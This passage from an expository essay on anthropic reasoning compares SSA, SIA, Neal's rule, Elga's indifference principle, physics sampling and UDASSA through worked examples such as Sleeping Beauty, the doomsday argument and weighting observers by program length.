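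Bostrom thinks your black beard should favour the first theory. But everyone in your minimal class has a black beard whichever theory is true, so a random member was certain to have one, and both theories stay at 1/2. If the class includes all three observers, a random member has a black beard with probability 2/3 on the first theory and 1/3 on the second, so the probability of the first theory rises to 2/3. The same problem is serious in cosmology. In a big enough universe, someone somewhere will make almost any observation by accident or delusion, whatever the true physics. With the minimal class, our data then couldn't favour one theory over another if both say the universe is this big.

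Azhar and colleagues nevertheless make the class as narrow as possible, so nobody has to decide whether Neanderthals are similar enough to us to be included. Their method can give Bostrom's answer if you predict the colour of your beard before you learn it. At that stage all three observers may share your subjective state, so the first theory predicts a black beard with probability 2/3. For evidence you have known for a long time, they suggest reasoning from a time before anyone discovered it, which makes the class larger. They admit it is hard to say what probability you would have given each theory at that time, when you didn't know what came later.

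A class this narrow belongs to one observer at one time, and two people in the same world can have different classes. Azhar and colleagues repeat an example in which half of all civilisations are large and half are small, each has exactly one astronomer, and nobody knows the size of their own civilisation. An astronomer should think her civilisation is equally likely to be large or small. If the large ones have a million people and the small ones a thousand, any other citizen should be about 99.9% sure of living in a large one.

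Friederich (2018), in *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology*, thinks that requiring identical information is too strict. He uses Bostrom's example of a dungeon with 100 prisoners, 90 in cells painted blue on the outside and 10 in cells painted red. The prisoners have different memories, so no two have the same information, but each can reasonably be 90% sure of being in a blue cell. Friederich's rule is to include exactly those observers you could be, given your background information, so a difference in memory matters only if it helps you rule out a cell.

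The meaning of "could be" depends on how you describe the other prisoners. You know you are not the one who grew up in Lyon, but you might be the one in cell 17. Azhar and colleagues would probably reach 90% as well, because they compare you with matching observers in every universe a theory allows. If the theory assigns prisoners to cells at random, someone with your memories is in a blue cell in 90% of those universes. The two proposals therefore disagree less than they seem to. This is also what Adlam calls superficially self-locating uncertainty, since the different answers belong to different possible worlds.

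Friederich applies his rule to a puzzle about Jupiter. One theory says that intelligent Jovians live in its atmosphere and greatly outnumber humans, and another says that there are none. Suppose there are 1,000 Jovians for every human if the first theory is true. If Jovians belong to your reference class, being human counts against that theory by a factor of 1,001, and you could all but rule out Jovians without looking at Jupiter. Friederich replies that you know you are human, so you could not be a Jovian, and being human doesn't count against the theory. You could try to set aside the fact that you are human, but it is unclear what else you would have to set aside with it. Friederich asks, for example, whether you could keep the results from particle accelerators that humans built.

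The factor applies again if you really could be a Jovian. Azhar and colleagues change the story so that "Jovians" are people on Earth with a gene that has no noticeable effects. On one theory, 100 billion people have the gene and 100 million don't. On the other, there are only the 100 million without it. You catch a disease and take a drug that cures people with the gene and makes everyone else worse. You get worse. Under the first theory, the probability of this was only 1/1,001, so even if your doctor was 99% sure of that theory beforehand, their confidence in it should fall to about 9%.

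Neither proposal gives a complete answer when scientists want a theory to explain something they have already measured. For example, the cosmological constant, which governs the accelerating expansion of the universe, may differ between regions of a multiverse. If your class includes only observers who measured our value, every theory that contains such observers predicts that value with certainty, so the prediction doesn't favor any of them over the others. Friederich therefore allows us to use less background information in such cases. He doubts that there is one best way to choose what to leave out, and requires only that we can work out who we could be and give the theories reasonable starting probabilities.

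Brewer and colleagues combine a narrow description with a wide class. Suppose Alice was born in Wales, has spent her life in a cell, and knows that Wales and the USA exist but not how many people live there. The chance that someone with exactly her memories exists is proportional to the population of Wales. The chance of selecting her at random, if she exists, is one divided by the combined population of both countries. The product is proportional to the Welsh share of that combined population. If she began by thinking every share equally likely, her probability that Wales is the larger country rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Brewer and colleagues argue, though only intuitively, that a wider class, such as the United Kingdom and North America, leads to the same conclusions once we write everything in terms of shares. The class must still be large enough for the question. If it included only Welsh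 people, the population of Wales would cancel out and Alice would learn nothing about its relative size.

Even if we agree on which observers match you, we still have to decide whether an observer who stays in the matching subjective state for longer should get more weight. Azhar and colleagues leave this undecided. Bostrom suggests dividing observers into moments by the amount of thought and experience they contain, rather than by clock time. Suppose two computers run the same hour of experience, but one runs twice as fast and finishes in half an hour. The slower computer accounts for two thirds of the total clock time, but only half of the total experience.

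## Weighing the candidates by counting them

Suppose you have confirmed that 1,024 inhabitants of World B match you. You still have to decide how to divide your belief among them if B is the actual world, and whether B is more likely to be actual because it contains more candidates than A. You could give every candidate in B an equal share and still think that the number of candidates has no bearing on whether B is actual.

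### Equal shares within one world

Elga answers the first question with a principle he calls Indifference: "Similar centered worlds deserve equal credence." Credence means degree of belief, and two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people at their centres can't tell their situations apart. Each candidate in World B therefore gets 1/1,024 of whatever probability B has. The principle applies only within one world. A brain in a vat in another possible world could have experiences exactly like yours, but Elga thinks it would be absurd to consider being that brain as likely as living your ordinary life.

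His argument uses a biased coin. Researchers put a man called Al to sleep, toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and make a perfect duplicate of him whichever way it lands. Al and the duplicate wake up in indistinguishable states. Elga makes three claims about what Al should then believe:

1. His probability for heads should be 10%, because he has learned nothing about the coin.
2. It should still be 10% if he learns that he is Al, because the researchers make the duplicate either way.
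3. It should still be 10% if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

To support the third claim, Elga changes the experiment so that the researchers wake only Al after heads and only the duplicate after tails. Whoever wakes up has exactly the information the third claim describes, and no new evidence about the coin. By the second claim, "tails and Al" is nine times as probable as "heads and Al", and by the third, so is "tails and duplicate". The two tails cases are therefore equally probable. The two heads cases are also equally probable, by the first claim, so each tails case has a probability of 45% and each heads case 5%.

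Azhar and colleagues defend a version for cosmology, the Principle of Self-Locating Indifference. Given a theory, an observer should predict her future as if she had been picked at random, with equal chances, from all the observers at particular instants who share her subjective state according to that theory. They argue that if the theory is correct, this method maximises the expected fraction of observers who predict correctly. Suppose 900 of the candidates in World B are about to see a green light and the other 124 a red one. Because they reason alike, they all make the same guess, and more of them will be right if they guess green.

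### Is there a right way to divide belief?

Adlam objects that the conclusions of arguments of this kind are already contained in their assumptions. She imagines that researchers make five copies of her, give them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and keep them in comas for a year on rations proportional to their numbers. When they wake, each copy bets on her own number. If they want the largest total winnings, they should all bet on 1, since two of the five have that number. But suppose they care about each copy in proportion to her body mass, an idea Adlam adapts from David Albert. If the masses end up proportional to the rations, the heaviest copy has 10/18 of the total mass, so they should all bet on 10.

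In the case of the copies, your choice of goal completely determines the odds, whereas when you bet on a coin, you still have to investigate the coin after choosing a goal. Adlam concludes that, for practical purposes, these probabilities only express how much you care about each candidate, and rationality doesn't require you to care about them equally. She thinks that aiming for true beliefs instead of winnings doesn't help, because you still have to choose whose beliefs should be true.

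Equal division is hard to defend as a basic principle of reasoning. Adlam's *Questioning Self-Location* compares it with the rule that outcomes are equally probable when you have no reason to favour one. If you divide the outcomes of a die roll into "one" and "not one", this rule gives "one" a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/6. We can choose the right division for a die by examining how people throw it. But no process places you in one of your duplicates, so we have nothing to examine, and dividing probability equally among observers has no better support than dividing it equally among kilograms.

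The philosopher David Builes had replied to the problem of choosing a division by pointing out that indifference comes with its own division, since it applies to completely specific centred worlds. He also argued that if you favour one candidate, your duplicate will favour the same one, which forces a strange disagreement between two people with the same evidence. Adlam answers that a principle requiring equal probabilities for the sides of every die would also come with its own division, but would be wrong about loaded dice. The disagreement shows a mistake only if there is a uniquely correct answer.

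She also rejects Elga's third claim. When only one person wakes up, the two remaining possibilities belong to different worlds, and the chance of heads settles how likely each is. She denies that the resulting 10% applies when both people are awake. Other critics call the argument circular because they think the third claim is justified only if we already assume indifference. Weatherson objects that principles of indifference usually confuse uncertainty with risk. Having no idea which of two people you are is different from knowing the odds are even. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) reaches Adlam's conclusion from a study of quantum mechanics, arguing that adding a principle to supply the probabilities amounts to postulating them.

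Adlam seems right that no experiment could confirm equal shares in the way that repeated throws confirm the odds for a die. But unequal shares also cause problems. In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (2026), Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues consider giving less weight to observers whose experiences massively deceive them. This would let you accept a theory on which most observers with your evidence are hallucinating, without concluding that you probably are too. Suppose each deceived observer gets a tenth of the normal weight. You are about to open your eyes, you know you will see a red wall, and you think there is a 1% chance that trick lighting will be responsible. Nobody is deceived while their eyes are closed, so the lower weight applies to the observer under the trick lighting only once their eyes are open. The probability of a trick then falls to about 0.1%, and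 you have become more confident that the lighting is normal by seeing what you knew you would see. Dogramaci and colleagues have no definition of "deceived" that avoids such results without being circular.

One could also treat equal shares as a hypothesis. Azhar (2018) did so in *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology*, before he co-wrote the defence of indifference. He paired each theory with an assumption about which observers we are likely to be and compared how probable each pair made our data. With the theory fixed, the data were more probable if we were typical of the observers who see them. When the theory also varied, some pairs that made us atypical made the data more probable than some pairs that made us typical.

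### Does a world gain weight from its candidates?

Equal shares don't determine how likely World B is. SSA, SIA and a rule that Radford Neal proposed in 2006 give different answers. Let R be the number of observers in a world who belong to your reference class, and let r be the number of those who match you.

Under SSA, you multiply the world's prior probability by r/R, the chance that a random member of the class has your evidence. SIA multiplies the prior by R. If you apply both, the combined factor is

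R × r/R = r,

which is the number of candidates. As Tomasik notes, the reference class no longer matters, provided it includes everyone who matches you. Writers therefore sometimes use "SIA" as a name for the combination.

Under Neal's rule, full non-indexical conditioning, you condition on everything you know, down to trivial memories, but only in the form "someone with this evidence exists". You multiply each world's prior by the probability that it contains at least one such person, and you don't use the fact that this person is you.

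World A starts with eight times the prior of World B. The last column of the table adds 1,047,552 observers to B who belong to the reference class but don't match you, which brings the class to 1,048,576.

| Rule | Factor for A | Factor for B | Result | Result with the extra observers in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1 | 1,024/1,024 = 1 | A favoured 8 to 1 | A favoured 8,192 to 1 |
| Neal's rule | 1 | 1 | A favoured 8 to 1 | A favoured 8 to 1 |
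| SIA with SSA | 1 | 1,024 | B favoured 128 to 1 | B favoured 128 to 1 |

Odds of 8 to 1 in favour of World A give it a probability of about 89%, and odds of 128 to 1 against it give it a probability of less than 1%. Under SSA, you also have to decide whether the extra observers belong in your reference class, and including them makes World B much less probable.

The result for Neal's rule depends on the assumption that the candidates certainly exist. Suppose the two theories specify only how many people there are, and each person has a one-in-a-billion chance of having exactly your memories. Brewer and colleagues give the chance of at least one match among N people as 1 − (1 − ε)^N, where ε is each person's chance of matching you. This is close to Nε when Nε is small. World B is then almost exactly 1,024 times as likely as A to contain someone like you, and Neal's rule also favours B by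 128 to 1. Under this rule, extra people count in a world's favour until a match is nearly certain, and after that they make almost no difference.

SIA treats your existence as evidence, and evidence has to rule something out. Dogramaci and colleagues use a model from earlier work by Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell, which adds a "null centre" to each world to represent the possibility that the world is actual and you are nobody in it. The most populous world here has 1,024 observers, so each observer in any world gets 1/1,024 of its own world's prior, and that world's null centre gets the rest. World A has a prior of 8/9, nearly all of which goes to its null centre, while World B's prior of 1/9 goes entirely to its observers. When you notice that you exist, you rule out the null centres, and B is then 128 times as probable as A.

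Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, doubts that this is the right comparison. If a forest has a pack of five wolves and a pack of ten, a wolf you spot at random comes from the larger pack with probability 2/3. If the forest instead has only one pack, equally likely to have five wolves or ten, and someone was going to show you a wolf in either case, seeing the wolf leaves the probabilities at one half. Worlds A and B resemble the single pack, because only one of them is actual. A defender of SIA can reply that you were guaranteed to see a wolf but not to exist. But if no person was waiting to be born into one world or the other, it is hard to say what your chance of existing refers to.

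When a theory allows several possible universes, Azhar and colleagues weight each by the number of observer-instants in your subjective state. They then compare rival theories by ordinary Bayesian updating on the resulting predictions. So if A and B are two possible outcomes of one theory, the 1,024 candidates count in favour of B, but if they are two theories, the number seems to make no difference. This distinction is natural in physics but less clear in Solomonoff induction. There, each of the two worlds has its own program, but we could also regard both as outcomes of one random process that types programs.

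### Sleeping Beauty

The best-known test of these rules is a puzzle about a woman called Beauty, who goes to sleep on Sunday. If a fair coin lands heads, researchers wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes up, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

SIA with SSA counts one awakening under heads and two under tails, so the probability of heads is 1/3. SSA alone gives 1/2 if the reference class contains only the awakenings, and it divides the other half equally between Monday and Tuesday under tails. Philosophers call the defenders of these answers thirders and halfers.

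Suppose Beauty learns that it is Monday. A thirder's probability for heads rises to 1/2. For a halfer who uses SSA, "heads and Monday" had probability 1/2 and "tails and Monday" had 1/4, so the probability of heads rises to 2/3. The researchers could wait until Monday night to toss the coin, in which case the halfer would be 2/3 sure that a fair coin nobody has tossed yet will land heads.

The halfer's answer also changes if the class includes Beauty's waking moments on Sunday. Dogramaci and colleagues count one moment per day, so the heads world has two moments with probability 1/4 each, and the tails world has three with probability 1/6 each. When Beauty wakes during the experiment, her probability for heads is 3/7. It is already 3/5 on Sunday, before anything has happened.

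The thirder has a different problem. On Sunday Beauty's probability for heads is 1/2, and she knows that it will be 1/3 when she wakes, although she will see nothing she doesn't already expect. This violates a principle called Reflection, which requires your present beliefs to match what you expect to believe rationally later. Her amnesia may excuse the violation. Walleghem (2026), in *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality*, defends the thirder's answer with a story about a prince who meets Beauty. For a visitor who arrives on Monday or Tuesday at random and finds her awake, the answer is 1/3, because he had a one-in-two chance of finding her awake if the coin landed heads and was certain to find her awake if it landed tails. But the visitor could have found her asleep, whereas Beauty could never have observed herself asleep.

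Adlam prefers a third answer, the double halfer's, in which the probability of heads is 1/2 when Beauty wakes and stays 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday. Adlam's view implies that learning where you are within a world can't tell you which world is actual. Neal's rule gives the same result if the awakenings are exactly alike, because someone wakes with this evidence, and someone wakes on Monday, whether the coin lands heads or tails. But if each awakening includes random details, such as the path of a fly across the ceiling, the details Beauty observes have two chances to occur under tails and one under heads, so Neal's rule gives about 1/3.

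The double halfer can't get both answers by ordinary updating from a single set of starting probabilities, unless "tails and Tuesday" starts at zero. Dogramaci and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose your starting probabilities give every observer some probability and match the chances of a fair coin, both at the outset and when you know the toss is still to come. Then you must sometimes draw different conclusions from "I have this evidence" than from "someone has this evidence".

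They also show that the "someone" version breaks down when indistinguishability is not transitive. Suppose World 1 contains one person, who sees a medium red wall, and World 2 contains two people, one who sees a slightly lighter wall and one who sees a slightly darker one. The person in World 1 can't tell her wall from either of the others, but the two people in World 2 can tell theirs apart. Each of the three has evidence that fits someone in both worlds, so none of them should change the odds between the worlds. But the person with the lighter wall can rule out being the person with the darker one, which removes some probability from World 2 only. One could compensate by giving the null centres of the two worlds different probabilities, but then the person with the medium wall, who rules out only the null centres, would have to change the odds instead.

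### Doomsday and the presumptuous philosopher

SSA can also lead to alarming predictions about the human future, as in the doomsday argument. Suppose that about 100 billion people have been born so far, and that you are the latest. One hypothesis is that there will be 200 billion people in total, and another is that there will be 200 trillion. If you are a random member of the class of all humans, the chance of having exactly your place in the birth order is a thousand times higher on the first hypothesis. If you began by giving early extinction a probability of 1%, that probability rises to about 91%, although you have learned nothing about wars, diseases or asteroids.

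SIA removes the effect by multiplying the second hypothesis's weight by a thousand, because that hypothesis contains a thousand times as many people. This exactly cancels the factor from SSA. Under Neal's rule the effect never arises, because the chance that someone with your traits is born at your place in the order is the same however many people come later. The economist Robin Hanson responds instead that you already know you are not a random human. In an example of his that Tomasik quotes, a fashion magazine's editor has reason to think she hears of fashions on their way in, while someone who never reads such magazines probably hears of them on their way out.

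Defenders of SSA can also choose a reference class that excludes people in very different eras, but Tomasik considers such choices arbitrary. SIA still gives some reason for pessimism, because it favours hypotheses on which civilisations at our stage are common. We see no sign that any of them have spread across the galaxy, so if they are common, something probably stops most of them after this stage.

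The standard objection to SIA is a story about a presumptuous philosopher. In Burock's version, physicists have two theories that fit the evidence equally well, one with a trillion observers and one with a trillion trillion. The philosopher tells them not to bother with further experiments, because SIA makes the second theory a trillion times as likely. If they experiment anyway and the result favours the first theory by a million to one, the philosopher still favours the second by a million to one. Under SSA, the theories stay equally likely if the same fraction of observers match you in both.

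While a match remains unlikely, Neal's rule favours theories in proportion to their populations, so it has much the same problem as SIA. Brewer and colleagues find this unacceptable for questions about life on other planets. Their own rule, full indexical conditioning, which they illustrate with Alice in Wales, also includes the chance of selecting you from the whole class, so the total population cancels out. But it again requires a reference class.

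Another problem with SIA is that combining it with a prior over all programs makes the total weight of the worlds infinite, so we can't rescale the weights to sum to one. In Worlds A and B, ten doublings of the number of candidates outweigh three extra bits of program. But a short addition to a program can repeat its contents an enormous number of times. If 30 more bits are enough to make 2^1,000 copies of every candidate, the longer program outweighs the original by a factor of 2^970. Other additions would produce far larger numbers, and there is no limit to how much weight a world can gain this way. Counting candidates across all computable worlds therefore requires limiting the count or giving some copies less weight.

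### When someone observes everything

Bostrom's main objection to rules like Neal's concerns freak observers, who make misleading observations through accident or delusion. In a large enough universe, every theory makes it certain that someone will make a given observation, so the fact that someone made it can't be used to test any of them. The minimal reference class has the same problem.

Suppose a physical constant has the value T1 under one theory and T2 under another, and 10^20 observers measure it under either theory. One measurement in a billion wrongly gives the other value. You measure T1. If the second theory is true, about 10^11 observers still measure T1, so under Neal's rule both theories keep their prior probabilities. Neal hoped the universe is too small for this to happen. Tomasik replies that Neal's rule itself favours universes large enough that someone like you is certain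 to exist.

Tomasik mentions a version of the problem for logic and credits it to Daniel Kokotajlo. A huge universe also contains people who have followed a faulty proof and think it is sound. "Someone has apparently proved this" would be true even if the conclusion were false, so checking a proof could never make you more confident in its conclusion.

The indifference principle solves part of the problem. If one multiverse contains ordinary regions of both kinds, nearly everyone who measures T1 is in a region where the value really is T1, so you probably are too. But dividing probability equally among the observers in a multiverse doesn't help you choose between two theories of what the multiverse contains.

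SSA does help if the class includes observers who got the other result. The probability that a random observer measures T1 is nearly one on the first theory and one in a billion on the second, so your measurement favours the first by about a billion to one. The class has to be this wide because, as Azhar (2018) derived, if it contains only the observers who see your data, the probability of the data is just the probability that someone sees them, however you weight the members. Azhar and colleagues, who keep the class narrow, avoid this by making the prediction before the measurement. They argue that without some assumption of typicality, observation could exclude almost no theory.

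SIA with SSA gives the same billion-to-one odds here, because 10^20 observers match you on the first theory and only 10^11 on the second. This agreement depends on the two universes having equal populations. If the second theory's universe has 10^12 times as many observers, 10^23 of them measure T1 by mistake, and SIA with SSA favours the second theory by a thousand to one. You would conclude that your measurement was probably wrong because the second theory's universe is so large. SSA alone would still favour the first theory by a billion to one.

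### Sampling physics instead of observers

To apply any of these rules, we have to say what counts as an observer. Tomasik doubts that there is a sharp physical boundary between observers and their surroundings, and proposes sampling physical stuff instead. Under his physics sampling assumption, you treat the piece of the universe you observe as a random piece of everything that exists. You then favour theories on which a larger fraction of the universe looks like what you see.

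His example uses universes made of bits, in which you can see three consecutive bits, and they are 111. There are two hypotheses about which strings exist:

- H1: 01001, 10000 and 1010011101.
- H2: 11111, 10111 and 110100111.

The strings under H1 contain 3 + 3 + 8 = 14 sequences of three neighbouring bits, and only one of them is 111. Under H2 there are 3 + 3 + 7 = 13, and five are 111, including three that overlap in the first string. Your observation therefore has probability 1/14 under H1 and 5/13 under H2. If the hypotheses were equally likely at first, H2 now has a probability of 70/83, or about 84%.

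This avoids the doomsday argument, because the amount of physical stuff is the same whether or not humans die out early. Freak observers are no problem either, since they make up a tiny fraction of the universe. A bigger universe gets no extra weight for containing more copies of you if it contains proportionally more of everything else.

But the assumption has a presumptuous result of its own, which Adrian Hutter pointed out to Tomasik. Suppose two theories are equally supported, and under each there is exactly one copy of everyone on Earth. Under the second, the universe has 10^100 times the volume, but the extra space is lifeless. The assumption favours the first theory by a factor of 10^100, so a philosopher could again tell the physicists to stop their experiments. For the same reason, it counts heavily against the view that our universe will expand forever and become almost entirely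 empty, and in favour of the view that it will eventually collapse.

Tomasik acknowledges that he has not settled what to sample, which might be volume, mass or computation. The choice can change whether World A or World B is favoured. If the worlds have the same volume, candidates are 1,024 times as dense in B, and sampling by volume favours B by 128 to 1. If B has 1,024 times the volume of A, the densities are equal and sampling by volume favours A by 8 to 1. But if the extra space in B is empty, sampling by mass still favours B by 128 to 1.

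## Weighing the candidates by the length of their descriptions

The counting rules need someone to decide what counts as an observer, and SIA breaks down if a short program can produce an enormous number of observers. UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption", is an attempt to avoid both problems. It weights observer-moments the way Solomonoff induction weights strings of data, so you are more likely to be an observer-moment that a short program can output than one that needs a long program.

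### Dai's proposal

Wei Dai proposed UDASSA in the late 1990s on everything-list, a mailing list about theories in which all possible universes exist. The programmer Hal Finney later set it out in *Summary of UDASSA*. The name combines the universal distribution (UD), which is essentially the prior of Solomonoff induction, with the absolute self-selection assumption (ASSA). The ASSA adapts Bostrom's SSA to moments, so that you treat your present observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments. Finney joined the two by letting the draw follow the universal distribution. He supposed that integers, universes and observers are all patterns of information, so he thought the distribution covered everything that exists.

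According to the page *UDASSA* on Issa Rice's wiki, the AI researcher Paul Christiano probably reinvented the theory in 2011. A reasoner who uses Solomonoff induction may explain its experiences by a lawful universe and its own place in it, and most of us would then ask how likely that universe is. Christiano left out that step and started from a probability distribution over experiences. Dai commented that this had been his main approach too, until he gave it up for updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy without first working out which observer it is. In *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, Dai (2019) says he gave it up slightly earlier, before he had developed updateless decision theory. Other people still use the theory, and the LessWrong topic page *UDASSA* lists an essay from May 2026 that applies it to ethics in infinite universes.

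### Adding up the programs

Solomonoff's M(x) counts the programs whose output begins with x, because its purpose is to predict what follows. UDASSA counts only the programs that output the observer-moment and nothing else:

weight of x = the sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over all programs p that output exactly x.

The programs must be self-delimiting, which means the machine can detect where a program ends without a separate marker. No program is then the beginning of another, so the weights of all programs sum to at most one.

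This limit prevents the infinite total that arose under SIA. Under UDASSA, all the programs that begin with a particular world program of L + 30 bits have a combined weight of at most 2^−(L + 30), even if the 30 extra bits make 2^1,000 copies of every candidate.

Copies still matter because, although people with exactly the same experience share a single string, each person gives programs another way to produce it. Finney strongly suspected that most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs in two parts, one that creates a universe and one that selects the observer, as in Hutter's rule. Hutter's rule picks the shortest pair, whereas UDASSA adds up the weights of all the pairs, so it can give odds. Your probability of living in World A is the share of your present moment's weight that comes from programs that run World A.

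### Two ways to find yourself in World B

The programs for Worlds A and B have L and L + 3 bits. One kind of location program searches the world for anything that matches you. Let r be its length, including the code that reads out your record once the search succeeds. In A the search finds one match, so the whole program has weight 2^−(L + r). In B it finds 1,024 matches and needs a 10-bit index to pick one of them. Each of the 1,024 resulting programs has weight 2^−(L + 3 + r + 10), and together they have

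1,024 × 2^−(L + r + 13) = 2^−(L + r + 3).

The number of copies cancels against the cost of the index, and A remains 8 times as likely as B.

A location program can instead give coordinates and read whatever is there. Suppose the two worlds are the same size, and giving a place and time and reading out the record takes v bits. Every copy has an address of the same length, so A contributes 2^−(L + v) and B contributes 1,024 × 2^−(L + 3 + v). B is now 128 times as likely as A.

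Both kinds of program exist, so we have to add them:

A : B = (2^−r + 2^−v) : 2^−3(2^−r + 2^(10−v)).

The odds depend only on the difference between r and v.

| Coordinates compared with search | Odds |
|---|---|
| 20 bits longer | 8 to 1 for A |
| 10 bits longer | 4 to 1 for A |
| 7 bits longer | about even |
| the same length | 64 to 1 for B |
| 20 bits shorter | 128 to 1 for B |

So the answer depends on which method has the shorter program, give or take a few bits. In effect, a search gives the same answer as SSA, and coordinates give the same answer as SIA combined with SSA.

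The search program works like a reference class. Suppose B also contains the 1,047,552 observers who don't match you, and the search finds all observers, not only those who match you. The index then needs 20 bits to cover 2^20 observers, and A becomes 8,192 times as likely as B, just as it did under SSA with the wider class. Coordinates correspond less exactly to SIA. If B had 1,024 times the volume of A, each address in B would need 10 more bits and the odds would return to 8 to 1 for A. The odds depend on how densely the candidates fill the world, as in Tomasik's physics sampling assumption.

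It is hard to say which program is shorter, and nobody can estimate either length to within 7 bits. Hutter's rough figures imply that the coordinates of one cubic metre and one second take about 328 bits, not counting the code that reads nerves, which a search would also need. If that code could also recognise nerves, the search would probably be shorter, because a loop that tries every place in turn would probably take far fewer than 328 bits. But code that reads a brain at a known address may be unable to distinguish a brain from a cloud of gas, and rejecting false matches might take thousands more bits.

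### How much can extra copies add?

Under SIA, the presumptuous philosopher favours a theory by a factor of a trillion because it contains a trillion times as many observers. Participants in online discussions have asked whether Solomonoff induction escapes this result. In one calculation, writing the number n takes log₂ n bits, so copy number n has weight 1/n. The weights of a trillion copies sum to about 28, so the larger theory is only about 28 times as likely as a theory with one copy.

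Even 28 is too high, because a self-delimiting program also has to mark where the number ends. A simple method is to write the number in binary and put one zero in front of it for every digit after the first. The number 1 then takes 1 bit, 2 and 3 take 3 bits each, and 4 to 7 take 5 bits each. The combined weights of these groups are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and the total never exceeds one. If every location program has to contain such a number, a world with one copy gets 1/2 and a world with a trillion copies gets almost 1. The extra copies can at most double the weight of a theory. This method also works for an infinite row of copies, even though probability can't be divided equally among infinitely many people.

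Coordinates give less protection against theories that posit many copies of you. If two theories have the same length and describe worlds of the same size, but one world contains a trillion times as many copies of you, the theory describing it still gets about a trillion times the weight. One reply is that theories compatible with what we see around us can't differ much in how densely our copies are packed, since we would notice any that were nearby. That seems right for our own neighbourhood, but a theory could still fill the rest of the universe with copies.

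The limit on extra copies also has a drawback, because it makes some copies less likely than others. Suppose that you and one exact copy of you wake up in Rooms 1 and 2, and the shortest program finds you by your room number, written as above. The weights are 1/2 and 1/8, so you should be 80% sure that you are in Room 1. It is hard to believe that the person in Room 2 should expect to be in Room 1 because 1 is written with fewer bits. This expectation also leads to bad bets. You would accept a bet that wins 30 dollars if you are in Room 1 and loses 70 if you are in Room 2, since you expect to gain 10. But your copy reasons in the same way, so whenever you are both offered the bet, you lose 40 dollars between you.

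Defenders can say that room numbers are only an illustration and that the shortest program probably locates each copy some other way. But every extra bit needed to locate a copy halves its weight, whatever the bits describe. Others treat the weights as a measure of how much you care about each copy, in line with Adlam's view that these probabilities only express concern. But caring four times as much about the person in Room 1 as about the person in Room 2 seems no easier to justify. The best defence is that equal weights are impossible in the infinite row, so any theory that covers it must favour some rooms. This is a good reason to accept unequal weights somewhere, but it doesn't explain why Room 1 should get four times the weight of Room 2.

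### Does Solomonoff induction take sides on Sleeping Beauty?

The same question about program length arises in a dispute over Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Some people argue that Solomonoff induction makes her a halfer. There is only one awakening after heads, but after tails a program needs one more bit to specify the day, so the heads awakening gets a probability of 1/2 and each tails awakening gets 1/4.

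*Solomonoff Induction and Sleeping Beauty* defends the thirder's answer. "Heads" identifies one awakening in one bit, and so does "Tuesday", because Beauty wakes on Tuesday only if the coin landed tails. The remaining awakening takes two bits, but it can be described in two ways, "Monday and tails" and "tails and Monday". Two 2-bit descriptions have the same total weight as one 1-bit description, so each awakening has a probability of 1/3.

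This count leaves out some descriptions, such as "Monday and heads". Suppose the first bit of a description determines whether it gives the coin or the day first, and the description stops as soon as only one awakening fits. If the coin comes first, heads gets 1/2 and each tails awakening gets 1/4. If the day comes first, Tuesday gets 1/2 and each Monday awakening gets 1/4. Averaging the two gives heads a probability of 3/8, which neither halfers nor thirders accept. *Solomonoff Induction and Sleeping Beauty* does not claim a proof for the general case, and even in this small case the answer depends on which descriptions we allow.

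Coordinates give the thirder's answer more directly. If a program specifies how the coin landed and then a time, and all times take the same number of bits, the three awakenings have equal weight. So Solomonoff induction gives the halfer's answer if the shortest programs search for awakenings and number them, and the thirder's answer if they use a clock.

A further argument against the halfer's version is that it leads you to accept bets that together can only break even or lose. A coin toss decides whether an experimenter copies you, and if so, one of the two resulting people will later die. While both are alive, a search program gives a probability of 1/2 that you are uncopied and 1/4 that you are each of the two. You accept a bet that wins 2 chocolate bars if you are uncopied and loses 1.9 if you are either of the two. You accept another that loses half a bar if you are the future survivor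 and wins a whole one if you are the other person. After the death, the search finds a single match in either case, so the probabilities that you are uncopied or the survivor become 1/2 each. You now accept a bet that loses 2 bars if you are uncopied and wins 2.1 if you are the survivor. Over all the bets, an uncopied person breaks even, the survivor loses 0.3 bars, and the person who died loses 0.9.

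If you used Solomonoff induction on a continuous record, you would refuse the last bet. Your survival would rule out your being the person who died, leaving odds of 2 to 1 that you are uncopied. UDASSA describes each moment separately, so it doesn't provide this defence if the shortest searches look only for people who are alive.

### Copies on thicker hardware

Supporters of UDASSA like its treatment of unusual hardware. A computer that simulates a person might have circuits two atoms thick, so that an engineer could split it into two working computers, each one atom thick. If two thin computers count for twice as much as the thick one, the split must create something valuable, but it is hard to say when, because the layers might be able to run separately before the engineer moves them apart, or might remain in contact afterwards.

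Using coordinates removes the difficulty. Suppose the address of one layer takes 300 bits. Before the split, the thick computer already counts twice, because each of its two layers has an address that leads to the person's experience. The two addresses have a total weight of 2^−299, and the split doesn't change that total. Kosoy, by contrast, used thicker wires as part of her argument that copies make no difference.

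Under UDASSA, simulated people have a reason to pay for thicker circuits, even though they would never notice the difference. Suppose you run on the thick computer and have to choose between moving to a thin one and tossing a coin to decide whether the simulation stops. Each option halves the expected weight of your future moments, so if you care about moments in proportion to their weight, you should be indifferent, though I suspect almost nobody would be.

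The result also depends on how the program uses coordinates to locate the machine. A program that searches for computers finds one machine before the split and two afterwards, so if the world contains a million other computers, the split almost doubles your share of the weight. Another program might find the machine at some early time and then follow it. That program hardly changes if the machine loses a layer, so thinning the circuits barely reduces your weight. If the machine splits, the program needs one more bit to specify which half to follow, and each half gets half of the weight.

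### What nobody knows about the shortest programs

All these calculations assume that the shortest programs consist of a world program followed by a separate location program. Finney only suspected that this is true. A program could save bits by making the two parts share code. For instance, it might reuse the bits of the world program as an address, giving the observer at that address far more weight than their neighbours.

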